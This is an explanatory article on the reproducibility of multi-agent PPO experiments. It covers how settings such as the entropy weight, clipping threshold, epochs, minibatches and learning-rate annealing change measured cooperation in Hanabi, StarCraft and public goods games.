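# Reproducibility of multi-agent PPO experiments: how training settings change conclusions about cooperation

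## What is multi-agent PPO, and what counts as cooperation in its experiments?

In the two-player version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25, agents from the same training run scored 24.51 together but averaged 15.45 with agents from other runs of the same program. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising one training setting from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average score with agents from other runs to 24.45 and barely changed the score with agents from the same run.

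Both cases used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for single learners such as simulated robots. Researchers have since applied it to groups of agents that learn side by side, and many claims about when such agents cooperate are based on experiments that use it. The number that changed in the Hanabi experiment was the entropy weight, one of about ten settings (hyperparameters) that the experimenter chooses and the program does not learn.

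### One training iteration

An agent's policy is a neural network that takes in what the agent observes and gives a probability for each available action. The return from a given moment is the sum of the rewards from then on, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ^k so that later rewards count for less. Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor. A second network, the critic, predicts the return from the present situation, and this prediction is the value estimate V. The advantage of an action is how much its outcome exceeded V.

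PPO usually builds the advantage A out of one-step surprises δ, where r_t is the reward at step t:

```
δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)
A_t = δ_t + (γλ)·δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²·δ_{t+2} + …
```

Suppose the critic predicted 10, the agent then received a reward of 1, and the critic now predicts 12. With γ = 0.99, the surprise is 1 + 0.99 × 12 − 10 = 2.88, so the action went better than expected. The parameter λ (lambda) sets how much later surprises count in the advantage estimate. At λ = 0, only the first surprise counts, so the estimate depends heavily on the critic. At λ = 1, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel out, and the estimate depends mostly on the rewards the agent received.

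Training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy plays in N parallel copies of the environment for T steps each, which gives N × T time steps of experience.
2. The program computes an advantage for every action in this batch.
3. It splits the batch into minibatches and takes one gradient step on each, that is, a small change of the network weights that lowers the loss. One pass over the whole batch is an epoch, and PPO makes several. With ten epochs and four minibatches, the same data drive forty gradient steps.
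4. The updated policy becomes the new "old policy", and the program discards the batch.

PPO keeps no replay buffer (a store of experience from the whole of training), as Yu, Velu and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. Agents therefore learn only from what they and their partners did in the latest batch. If cooperative actions become rare, the next batch contains few examples of them, and PPO does not reuse older ones.

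### The loss and its settings

Each gradient step lowers a loss with three parts:

```
L = − mean[ min( ratio·A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) ]
    + c_v · mean[ (V − R)² ]
    − c_e · mean[ H ]

ratio = π_new(action | observation) / π_old(action | observation)
H     = − Σ π·log π, summed over the available actions
```

The top line is the clipped policy term. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, but clipping limits the change. For example, if an action has a positive advantage and a probability of 0.10 under the old policy, and ε = 0.2, the term stops growing once the probability reaches 0.12, and that sample no longer pushes it higher. The minimum makes this limit one-sided, so a sample still has its full effect if the probability has moved in the wrong direction. The middle line is the squared error of the value estimate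 V against the target return R. The last line rewards entropy H, which is largest when the agent chooses evenly among its actions and zero when it always picks the same one.

| Setting | What it is |
|---|---|
| Entropy weight, c_e | How strongly the loss rewards randomness in the agents' choices |
| Value-loss weight, c_v | How much the critic's error counts in the total loss |
| Clipping threshold, ε | The change in the probability ratio beyond which PPO gives no further reward for moving |
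| Update epochs | The number of passes over each batch |
| Minibatches | The number of parts into which the program splits a batch |
| Discount factor, γ | How much later rewards count |
| Advantage parameter, λ | How far the advantage relies on observed rewards instead of the critic |
| Learning rate | The size of a gradient step |
| Learning-rate annealing | A schedule that lowers the learning rate during training |
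| Gradient clipping | A cap on the length of the gradient |

Notation varies between papers. Schulman and colleagues write an objective to maximise, so their signs are the reverse of those above, and they call the two weights c_1 and c_2. Forkel and colleagues write α for the entropy weight. The values also vary, even between papers that look alike. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) and *MAPPO-LCR* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), which studies a public goods game, both set ε = 0.2, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, but the first uses a learning rate of 0.0001 and the second uses 0.001.

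### Shared rewards and social dilemmas

In a shared-reward task, all agents receive the same reward, so none can gain at the others' expense. Cooperating means coordinating, and each agent has to fit its actions to the others', usually without seeing everything they see. A social dilemma is a game in which each agent gains by defecting, although all would be better off if all cooperated. *PPO-ACT* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a conflict between the individually rational choice and the collective optimum.

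*MAPPO-LCR* studies this conflict in a spatial public goods game. Agents sit on a 200 by 200 grid, and each belongs to five overlapping groups of five, one centred on itself and one on each of its four neighbours. A cooperator contributes 1 unit to the pot of each of its groups, and a defector contributes nothing. The game multiplies each pot by an enhancement factor r and divides it equally among the five members. In a group with N_C cooperators, a defector's payoff is r·N_C/5 and a cooperator's is r·N_C/5 − 1.

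A cooperator gets back only r/5 of its own unit. At r = 4, a population of cooperators earns 15 units per agent and round, and a population of defectors earns 0. Yet a single agent that defects among cooperators earns 16. The temptation disappears at r = 5, where a contributed unit pays for itself. Yang, Xiang and colleagues vary r from 3 to 6, so their experiments run from a social dilemma into a game in which cooperating is simply the better choice. (This is the arithmetic of a single round. Over many rounds cooperation could also pay below r = 5, if neighbours learned to answer it in kind.)

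Five benchmarks recur in the literature. All but the last have a shared reward.

- In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), by Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, each unit of a small army is a separate agent that acts on its own limited view, and the army has to defeat one that the computer controls.
- Hanabi, which Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed as a test for AI, is a card game for two to five players who see everyone's cards except their own and have to build five coloured stacks with the help of a limited supply of hints.
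- Overcooked is a video game about preparing and delivering meals in a shared kitchen, which Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024), in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, use to test agents with new partners in new kitchens.
- Yokai, in the version by Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, asks players to group face-down cards by colour, with ambiguous hints and a large bonus for stopping early, which they forfeit if the grouping turns out to be wrong.
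- The spatial public goods game is the social dilemma described above.

### IPPO, MAPPO and parameter sharing

When several agents learn at once, each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are part of it. Two common ways to apply PPO in this setting differ in what information the critic receives. In independent PPO (IPPO), an agent's value estimate uses only that agent's own observations. In multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), it may use information about the whole system. This gives the agents no extra information during play, because the critic is needed only for training. In Hanabi, for example, Yu and colleagues give MAPPO's critic the agent's own cards, which are always hidden from the policy.

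Local and global information are less clearly separated in practice than their names imply. In *MAPPO-LCR*, the critic receives the entire grid, while each agent's policy receives three numbers: the agent's current choice, the number of cooperators in its group, and the share of cooperators in the whole population. The last number is global information, and the policy uses it during play as well as in training.

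Independent agents can still share a network. With parameter sharing, all agents use the same network weights and behave differently only because they observe different things. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues share weights among the agents in IPPO, and Yu and colleagues do so in both IPPO and MAPPO wherever the agents have the same kinds of observations and actions. The effect of sharing depends on the task. In *Supplementary Materials of The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues trained MAPPO with and without sharing on ten SMAC maps. On the easy map 1c3s5z, the median win rate was 100% with sharing and 99.1% without. On the hard map MMM2 it was 90.6% with sharing and 13.0% without, and on 6h_vs_8z it was 88.3% and 11.4%. A paper that reports MAPPO results without saying whether the agents share weights therefore omits a setting that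 can greatly change the win rate.

### Three measures of cooperation

Papers on shared-reward tasks mostly report the self-play return, which is the team score or win rate of agents that trained together. Researchers still have to choose how to calculate it. For SMAC, Yu and colleagues play 32 test games after each training iteration, take the median of the last ten win rates as the result of a run, and then take the median over six runs. For Hanabi, they report both the average over runs and the best run. With five players, IPPO averages 20.75 and scores 22.54 in its best run.

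Papers on social dilemmas report the cooperation fraction, the share of agents or actions that are cooperative at the time of measurement. It can be computed only if the rules of the game mark an action as cooperative, so it does not apply to a StarCraft battle. In the public goods game, it carries the same information as the team score, because the payoff formula implies that the average payoff is 5(r − 1) times the cooperation fraction. The fraction does not show how the cooperation comes about. A value of 40% could mean that two agents in five always cooperate, or that every agent cooperates two times in five. The entropy weight directly affects which of these occurs.

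Cross-play return is the score of agents with partners from other training runs. For a two-player game, let J be the expected score of a pair. The cross-play return of two runs averages over both ways of mixing them:

```
XP(run 1, run 2) = ½·[ J(player 1 of run 1, player 2 of run 2)
                     + J(player 1 of run 2, player 2 of run 1) ]
```

When there are many runs, researchers record the score for each pairing of runs in a square table. The diagonal gives the self-play return, and the average of the other cells gives the cross-play return.

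A small game from Forkel and colleagues shows how much the two can differ. Both players choose an action at the same time, and both receive the reward listed in the table for that pair of actions.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent plays B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent plays C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One training run may settle on A and another on B. Each pair scores 2 in self-play, the best possible result, but a player from the first pair and a player from the second score −2 together, the worst possible result. Neither player has made a mistake that self-play could have revealed, since nothing in the game favours A over B. Across many runs, with half on A and half on B, the average cross-play return is 0. Pairs that always play C score only 1, but they also score 1 with C-players from any other run. The A and B pairs therefore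 have a higher team score than the C pairs (2 against 1) but a lower cross-play return (0 against 1).

The toy game also shows why a few runs can mislead. If each run picks A or B with equal chance, four runs will all agree one time in eight, and an experimenter would then report a perfect cross-play return of 2.

A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores does not prove cooperation, so the gap has to be read alongside the scores themselves. In the public goods game, agents from different runs that always defect are compatible with each other, but nobody contributes anything. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for the larger, 16-card version of Yokai, where IPPO scores 0.0 in both self-play and cross-play.

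Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, came to regard a high cross-play return as necessary for playing well with humans. Chirra and colleagues add that it is not sufficient, because partners from other runs of the same algorithm are still much more alike than the strangers an agent may meet.

### Three senses of reproducibility

In the narrowest sense, a result is reproducible if running the same code produces it again. Each run has a seed, the number that fixes its random draws, and with new seeds the outcome should stay within the reported spread. That spread can be wide. On the SMAC map 3s5z_vs_3s6z, Yu and colleagues report a median win rate of 84.4% for MAPPO with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points over six seeds, so a faithful rerun with one seed could have a win rate almost anywhere between 50% and 100%.

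A stricter sense of reproducibility requires that a new implementation, written by someone else from the published description, gives the same result. Descriptions leave room for differences. For example, many versions of PPO limit how far the value estimate can move in one update, and compare the critic's error with and without that limit. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues print a formula that takes the smaller of the two errors, while the formula of Yu and colleagues takes the larger, so an implementation that follows one paper exactly will differ from one that follows the other.

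*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such differences matter in Yokai. It compared 22 variants of IPPO with Other-Play, a technique that shows each agent a randomly relabelled version of the game so that arbitrary conventions don't help. The variants differed in network type, weight initialisation, value clipping, annealing and several other details, and each had eight seeds. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from another, a difference well within the margin of error. This is encouraging, but it covers only the 11 variants whose agents reached a self-play score of 5. The other 11 didn't learn the game well enough to be included, so implementation greatly affected whether agents became competent, even though it made no visible difference to compatibility among those that did.

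In the third sense, a result is reproducible if its conclusion holds under other reasonable settings, and the Hanabi conclusion does not. Earlier papers had reported that IPPO agents coordinate very poorly with partners from other runs. Rerunning such an experiment with an entropy weight of 0.01 would have confirmed this, and a careful new implementation with the same weight probably would have too, but the finding reflected that setting more than IPPO itself.

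The word "reasonable" matters in that definition because any algorithm will fail with an absurd learning rate, and such a failure proves nothing. A setting can count as reasonable if an informed experimenter could have chosen it before seeing the results. How much checking a conclusion needs depends on the kind of claim it makes. One good setting is enough to show that PPO agents can coordinate with strangers in Hanabi. The claims that they cannot, or that MAPPO agents cooperate more than IPPO agents, cover all the settings that someone else might reasonably have used, so a single configuration supports them only weakly, however many seeds are run.

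## How do clipping, epochs, minibatches and annealing control the size of updates?

PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, but only the first uses data from the current policy. Later steps use data from an older version of the policy. The probability ratio partly corrects for this by weighting each recorded action according to how much more or less likely it has become.

When several agents learn at once, each agent's data also become outdated as the others change, and its own probability ratio does not correct for this. Suppose a StarCraft unit did well in the batch by advancing because a teammate beside it drew the enemy's fire. After a few gradient steps, the teammate tends to hang back and advancing has become a mistake, but the recorded rewards still favour it. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) divides the shift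 in an agent's experience into an endogenous part, caused by its own update, and an exogenous part, caused by the other agents' updates. The standard guarantee that a small enough update improves the policy comes from trust region policy optimization, a predecessor of PPO, and covers only the endogenous part.

Each additional learner adds to the change an agent faces from outside its own policy, so update size matters more in a team than for a single learner. Update size depends jointly on the clipping threshold ε, the number of gradient steps per batch and the learning rate.

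### What clipping limits

For a single sample, the clipped term pushes the ratio either at full strength or not at all. With ε = 0.2, the cases are:

| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Full push up | Full push up | No push |
| Negative advantage | No push | Full push down | Full push down |

Take an action with a negative advantage and an old probability of 0.10. Its sample stops pushing once the probability has fallen to 0.08.

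Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move further, but it does not hold the policy in place. A sample past the threshold exerts no pull back towards it. All samples also share the same network weights, so the steps that other samples call for can carry the ratio further out, as Wijesundara, Baisero and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out. A single large step can also jump well past the threshold, because the loss registers the crossing only afterwards. (Gradient clipping is a separate limit.)

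On the first gradient step after each batch is collected, the new and old policies are identical, so every probability ratio equals 1 and clipping does nothing. With one epoch and one minibatch, each batch gets only that step, so the clipping range ε has no effect on training.

Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, measured how far the ratios move from 1 when a single learner controls Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They used ε = 0.1, the best of the values they tried, and lowered the learning rate linearly from 0.0003 to 0. The ratios ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48, far outside the clipping range of 0.9 to 1.1. Within one iteration, some action became roughly 140 times less likely and another more than four times as likely. More epochs widened the range further. Their alternative method drops clipping, computes the average distance of the ratios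 from 1 after each epoch, and ends the iteration once that average passes a threshold. It outperformed PPO on many simulated control tasks, all with a single learner.

In StarCraft, the ratios went less far outside the clipping range. On 2s3z, a map with five agents, Sun and colleagues found ratios above 1.2 with ε = 0.1 and up to 1.6 with ε = 0.3, and the range of ratios again grew with the number of epochs. Clipping did limit the average change in policy, which they measured by total variation distance, the amount of probability that an update shifts from some actions to others (going from 50/50 to 60/40 is a distance of 0.1). After 100 epochs on one batch, all the average distances were below 0.2 with ε = 0.1, whereas without clipping they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 0.8.

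Clipping is imperfect, but it was essential to IPPO's results. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trained IPPO on six SMAC maps with policy clipping, value clipping, both or neither. With neither, it did poorly on all six. Policy clipping accounted for most of the difference, while value clipping helped on some maps, such as corridor and MMM2. To test whether clipping merely slows learning, they also lowered the learning rate of the unclipped version, but this did not recover the lost performance.

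The published settings make this result somewhat puzzling. On corridor, they specify one epoch and minibatches of 3,072 samples. If each agent's step counts as one sample, eight copies of the game with six agents and 128 steps give 6,144 samples, enough for only two gradient steps per batch. Clipping cannot act on the first step, so its whole effect would have come from the second. The ablation is good evidence that removing clipping hurts performance, but it does not explain why.

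### Why the threshold depends on the number of agents

IPPO and MAPPO clip each agent's probability ratio separately. The team's behaviour depends on the joint probability of all the agents' actions, and when agents choose independently, the joint ratio is the product of the individual ones. If each of 10 agents makes its action 1.2 times as likely, the joint action becomes 1.2^10 ≈ 6.2 times as likely. If each agent's ratio is 0.8, the joint probability falls to about 11% of its old value. To keep the joint ratio at 1.2, each agent's ratio could rise to only 1.2^(1/10) ≈ 1.018, a clipping threshold of about 0.018. With 27 agents, the threshold would be about 0.007.

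This is the extreme case, in which all agents move to the limit in the same direction. If the action probabilities of five agents change by a factor of 1.2 and those of the other five by 0.8, the joint probability changes by a factor of only 0.82. But movement in the same direction is plausible in a shared-reward task, because MAPPO weights all agents' actions at each timestep by an estimate of the same team advantage.

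Sun and colleagues derive a similar rule from theory. The first bound below is for a single learner, and the second is for agent k in a team of N. J is the expected return, L is the new policy's return as predicted from the old data, U_j is the predicted gain from agent j's change, ξ is the largest possible absolute advantage, and TV is the total variation distance.

```
Single learner:  J(new) ≥ L(new) − [4γξ / (1 − γ)²] · α²
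                 α = largest TV in any state

N learners:      J_k(new) − J_k(old)
                   ≥ 1/(1 − γ) · { Σ_j U_j − [2Nγξ / (1 − γ)] · α }
                 α = Σ_j (average TV of agent j)
```

In the second bound, the penalty depends on the agents' total movement. Sun and colleagues also prove that an agent's average distance is at most ε if its ratios stay between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε. N agents can then move by at most Nε in total, so keeping the total below a limit δ requires a threshold of δ/N for each agent. With δ = 0.2 and 10 agents, the threshold is 0.02, close to the 0.018 above.

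The bound supports dividing by N, but it is too loose to guarantee that an update helps. The predicted gains total at most 2ξα, because no advantage exceeds ξ. With 10 agents and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 1,980ξα, so the right-hand side of the bound is negative for any change of policy. Making the update smaller does not fix this, because the gain and the penalty shrink in proportion. In the single-learner bound, the penalty shrinks with the square of the policy change, so the gain can exceed the penalty if the update is small enough.

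The experiments give better support. At a fixed ε of 0.1, the summed distance grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. On four SMAC maps, ε = 0.1 gave the best returns, while training with 0.5 or 1.0 soon stalled, especially on 10m_vs_11m and 27m_vs_30m, which have teams of 10 and 27 agents. For these two maps, Sun and colleagues recommend values below 0.1, such as 0.08, 0.05 or 0.03. On maps with five and eight agents, 0.01 was too small for the policy to improve much. The useful thresholds were therefore larger than the joint-ratio calculation implies, and several times larger for 27 agents.

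They also tried clipping the joint ratio, which is the product of the agents' individual ratios. With the same ε, this worked better than clipping each agent's ratio separately on both large maps, and the gap widened as ε rose to 0.5. But the same ε is much stricter for the joint ratio, because with ten agents it reaches 1.1 when each agent's ratio rises by about 1%. The comparison adds to the evidence that limiting the team's total movement helps, but it is weaker evidence that the joint ratio is the right quantity to clip.

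Yu and colleagues used ε = 0.2 on 27m_vs_30m, and MAPPO still won 93.8% of its games, even though the joint factor could in principle reach 1.2^27 ≈ 137. This is probably because they took only five gradient steps per batch, too few for many ratios to get near the threshold.

### Epochs, minibatches and batch size

The number of gradient steps per batch (epochs times minibatches) varies enormously between experiments.

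| Experiment | Epochs | Minibatches | Gradient steps per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, corridor and 27m_vs_30m | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Yu and colleagues, MMM2 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Yu and colleagues, most easy SMAC maps | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Wijesundara and colleagues, range of the search | 2 to 8 | 2 to 8 | 4 to 64 |
| A typical choice for single-agent continuous control | 10 | 32 | 320 |

An extra epoch requires no new experience, but it moves the policies further from the ones that produced the data. Splitting the batch into minibatches also adds gradient steps, and it makes each step noisier. With four minibatches, each step averages over a quarter of the samples, so its random error is about twice as large, because the error of an average falls with the square root of the number of samples, at least when the samples are independent. Fifteen epochs on an unsplit batch and five epochs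 on three minibatches both make fifteen steps, but the second setting uses each sample five times instead of fifteen, and its steps have about 1.7 times the noise.

Changing the batch size in a run of fixed length also changes the number of updates. In SMAC, Yu and colleagues collect 400 steps from each of 8 copies of the game, or 3,200 time steps per batch. A run of 10 million time steps then has 3,125 iterations, giving 46,875 gradient steps with 15 epochs per iteration or 15,625 with 5. Doubling the batch size would halve these numbers and reduce the noise in each gradient step.

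### The five-factor ablation of MAPPO

The best-known advice on these settings comes from Yu and colleagues, who varied five factors in experiments that all used MAPPO. They ran the experiments on SMAC, the football simulator Google Research Football, and the multi-agent particle environments (MPE). MPE consists of simple two-dimensional tasks such as Spread, in which agents have to cover a set of landmarks.

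| Factor | Options | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Value normalisation | On or off | Never hurt and often helped; critical in Spread |
| Critic's input | Four descriptions of the global state in SMAC | Best with both global and agent-specific information |
| Epochs and minibatches | 5, 10 or 15 epochs; 1, 2 or 4 minibatches | Fewer epochs and no splitting worked best on hard tasks |
| Clipping threshold | From 0.05 to 0.5 | Small values were slower but more stable; values from 0.2 up often gave worse final results |
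| Batch size | Multiples of the main batch size | Performance was poor below a critical size; larger batches could waste experience |

Value normalisation rescales the critic's targets using a running average and standard deviation, and the program converts the critic's predictions back to the original scale before computing advantages. This matters most where returns vary widely, as in Spread, where they range from below −200 to 0.

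Joining all the agents' observations to form the critic's input worked badly, particularly with many agents. The global state that SMAC provides worked better but did less well on hard maps, probably because it omits details such as which actions an agent has available. Adding the agent's own observation to the global state fixed this. Removing the resulting duplicate information helped on only a few maps. The median win rate rose from 63.3% to 84.4% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and from 85.9% to 93.8% on 27m_vs_30m, and elsewhere the two versions were within about three points of each other. The difference on 3s5z_vs_3s6z is uncertain because results there vary widely between seeds.

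Data reuse had larger effects. With 15 epochs, MAPPO consistently learned worse policies on the selected SMAC maps, especially MMM2 and corridor. With four minibatches it failed to solve any of the selected maps, and one minibatch was best on 22 of 23. On the two easiest MPE tasks, all choices led to the same final score, and learning was faster with 15 epochs. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend at most 10 epochs for hard tasks, 15 for easy ones, and not splitting the data into minibatches. They suggest that using fewer epochs helps by limiting how much the agents' policies change per batch. The minibatch result does not isolate this cause, because going from one minibatch to four quadruples the number of gradient steps and also makes each step noisier.

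*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* recommends keeping the clipping parameter ε below 0.2. However, its table of settings lists ε = 0.2 for 19 of 22 SMAC maps and 0.05 for the other three, and it lists two minibatches for MMM2. Anyone who wants to reproduce the paper's win rates has to use the settings in the table.

Later work supports and refines the advice to keep the clipping threshold small. Yu and colleagues used the same ε for the policy and the critic, so the benefit of a small ε could have come from clipping either one. Sun and colleagues left the critic unclipped and still found small thresholds best, which suggests that the benefit comes from clipping the policy. They also related the best threshold to the number of agents. Lee, Oh and Lee (2026) use a small threshold too, training IPPO and MAPPO with ε = 0.05 and four epochs in *TABX*, a new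 battle simulator. But their learning rate is 0.004, eight times the one Yu and colleagues used in SMAC, so the small threshold alone does not make their updates small.

The advice on the critic's input has proved less reliable as a general rule. In three TABX scenarios where agents can see most of what they need, IPPO's local critic led to higher win rates than MAPPO's global one. In a scenario that requires global coordination, MAPPO eventually won nearly every game while IPPO continued to perform poorly. Across eight scenarios, the algorithm with the more accurate critic tended to earn the higher return (the differences between the algorithms in value error and in return had a correlation of −0.82). Global information seems to help when it makes the critic more accurate, which it doesn't always do.

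### An alternative to clipping

Wijesundara and colleagues argue that clipping suits teams badly. An agent's advantage is noisy because it depends on its teammates' actions, and this noise pushes some probability ratios far from 1. Clipping then keeps those samples from contributing to the update. They also object that the clipping range is additive, extending by ε on either side of 1. With ε = 0.2, an action's probability can fall to 0.8 of its old value before clipping applies. Reversing that fall would take a factor of 1.25, but clipping applies to increases above 1.2.

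An earlier method, multi-agent simple policy optimization (MASPO), replaces clipping with a quadratic penalty. Wijesundara and colleagues propose multi-agent ratio symmetry (MARS), whose penalty treats a ratio and its inverse alike. For a ratio r, the objectives to maximise are:

```
MASPO:  r·A − [|A| / (2ε)] · (r − 1)²
MARS:   r·A − w · (r + 1/r − 2),   w = A / (1 − 1/target²)
```

The experimenter chooses one target ratio above 1 for positive advantages and one below 1 for negative advantages. Suppose A = 1 and the target is 1.2, which makes w about 3.27. At r = 1.2, the slopes of the gain and the penalty cancel. At r = 1.5, the total slope is 1 − 3.27 × (1 − 1/1.5²) ≈ −0.82, so the sample's gradient moves the ratio back towards the target, whereas under clipping the gradient would be zero. As r approaches 0, the MARS penalty grows without limit, so the loss does not favour reducing an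 action's probability to zero.

The argument against MASPO is weaker than the one against clipping. Wijesundara and colleagues write that a large negative advantage can overwhelm MASPO's finite penalty and drive an action's probability towards zero. But in the formula above, the penalty grows with the size of the advantage. For any negative advantage, the two balance at r = 1 − ε, and below that point the sample pushes the ratio back up. Other samples could still lower the probability through the shared weights, and MASPO, unlike MARS, has only limited resistance to this.

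They compared the three methods on 47 cooperative tasks in eight environments. For each task, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings for methods with one trust-region parameter and 80 for methods with two, with five seeds per combination. The final runs were twice as long and used ten seeds. Each score below is an average over the middle half of the runs, with results rescaled so that 0 is the lowest on each task and 1 is the highest.

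| Environment | MAPPO | MASPO | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaxMen (exploring a maze) | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| RWARE (warehouse robots) | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| AeroJAX (aerial combat) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| SMAX (StarCraft-like battles) | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| MPE | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Search and Rescue | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| JaxNav (robot navigation) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Connector (routing) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

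MARS matched or beat MAPPO and MASPO everywhere, but its large gains were in PaxMen and RWARE, where rewards are sparse. The search allowed MARS targets as low as 0.1 and as high as 10, while MAPPO's threshold could not exceed 0.2, so wider limits alone might have helped MAPPO explore. Wijesundara and colleagues tested this by giving MAPPO and MASPO separate upper and lower limits with the same wide range and 80 trials. MARS was still more stable, but they tested only one task in AeroJAX and one in JaxNav, so the question remains open for PaxMen and RWARE. The search also always split the batch into at least two minibatches, so MAPPO never ran with the unsplit batch that Yu and colleagues recommend.

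### Learning-rate annealing

Clipping and the number of gradient steps usually stay fixed during a run, while annealing makes the steps smaller as training goes on. The most common schedule is linear. In a run of T steps with starting rate r₀, the rate at step t is r₀ × (1 − t/T). It thus depends on the planned length of the run, as this example with a starting rate of 0.0005 shows:

| Environment steps so far | Rate in a 10-million-step run | Rate in a 20-million-step run |
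|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 4 million | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |
| 8 million | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 10 million | 0 | 0.00025 |

At 8 million steps, the learning rate in the longer run is three times that in the shorter one, and its average up to that point is a third higher. The two runs are therefore different experiments even when compared at the same step count, and even if every listed setting except the run length is identical. So the first half of a 20-million-step run cannot replace a finished 10-million-step run.

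A constant rate avoids this problem because a shorter run is then the beginning of a longer one. On MMM2, MAPPO's median win rate was 51.6% at a rival method's smaller step budget and 90.6% after longer training. Yu and colleagues list no schedule among their settings, and if the rate was constant, these figures are two points on the same learning curve. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues and Wijesundara and colleagues both state that they used no annealing. Schedules that lower the rate in sudden steps, as in some public goods studies, need the same care.

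Annealing might also affect which convention a team ends up with. In the toy game with actions A, B and C from the previous section, suppose a partner plays A with probability p and B otherwise. Playing A then earns 4p − 2 on average and playing B earns 2 − 4p. Once chance pushes p above one half, A earns more than B, so both players shift towards A and the convention strengthens itself, whatever the learning rate. A falling learning rate makes later random changes too small to reverse this. It also gradually weakens the entropy bonus's ability to make the players' choices more random, because the bonus acts through gradient steps too.

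There is little evidence for this second effect. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* reports the size of ratios in annealed runs with a single robot, which has no partner to form a convention with. Annealing varied in the Yokai comparison by Wolski and colleagues, and agents from different variants coordinated about as well as agents from the same one. But those agents trained with Other-Play, which discourages arbitrary conventions, and several details changed at once. A direct test would be to train pairs from the same seeds with a constant and a falling learning rate, save the policies at regular intervals, and record how often a pair changes its convention late in training. If annealing freezes conventions, late changes should be rarer in the runs with a falling rate.

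## What do the entropy weight, value-loss weight, gradient clipping and discounting change?

PPO's clipping threshold, the number of gradient steps and the learning rate limit how far a policy moves in one update. The entropy weight and the discount factor change which policy is optimal. The value-loss weight and gradient clipping affect how each gradient step is divided between the policy and the critic, but don't change which policy is optimal.

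### How the entropy weight sets a probability

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, and the better one pays D more than the other. If the agent picks the better action with probability p, its expected payoff and entropy bonus add up (apart from a constant) to F(p):

```
F(p)  = p·D + c_e·H(p),    H(p) = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p)

dF/dp = D − c_e·log( p / (1 − p) ) = 0

p     = 1 / (1 + exp(−D / c_e))
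```

The entropy bonus changes the best policy from always picking the better action to sometimes picking the worse one. How often it picks the worse one depends only on the ratio D/c_e. The better action has a probability of 73% when the ratio is 1, 95% when it is 3, and 99.3% when it is 5.

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive the same rule for any number of actions: each action's probability is proportional to exp(payoff/c_e). They also point out that rescaling the rewards can replace the entropy weight. For example, doubling every payoff has the same effect on the best policy as halving c_e. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) likewise concludes that the ratio of the entropy weight to the reward scale determines how much an agent explores. Readers therefore need to know the size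 of the rewards to interpret an entropy weight of 0.01.

With several agents, D depends on what the others do, and the bonus can raise or lower cooperation. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. An agent gets 2 more by defecting against a cooperator and 1 more by defecting against a defector. If both agents play the best policy for c_e = 1, each cooperates about 23% of the time, entirely because of the bonus. At c_e = 0.1, each cooperates about once in 20,000 choices.

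In a stag hunt, the entropy bonus works against cooperation. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) uses a version in which two agents get 4 each if both play A and 2 each if both play B. If they differ, the A-player gets 0 and the B-player gets 3. A is the better choice only if the partner plays A more than two thirds of the time. Against a partner that chooses at random, A earns 2 on average and B earns 2.5, so early in training, when policies are nearly random, both agents learn to prefer B.

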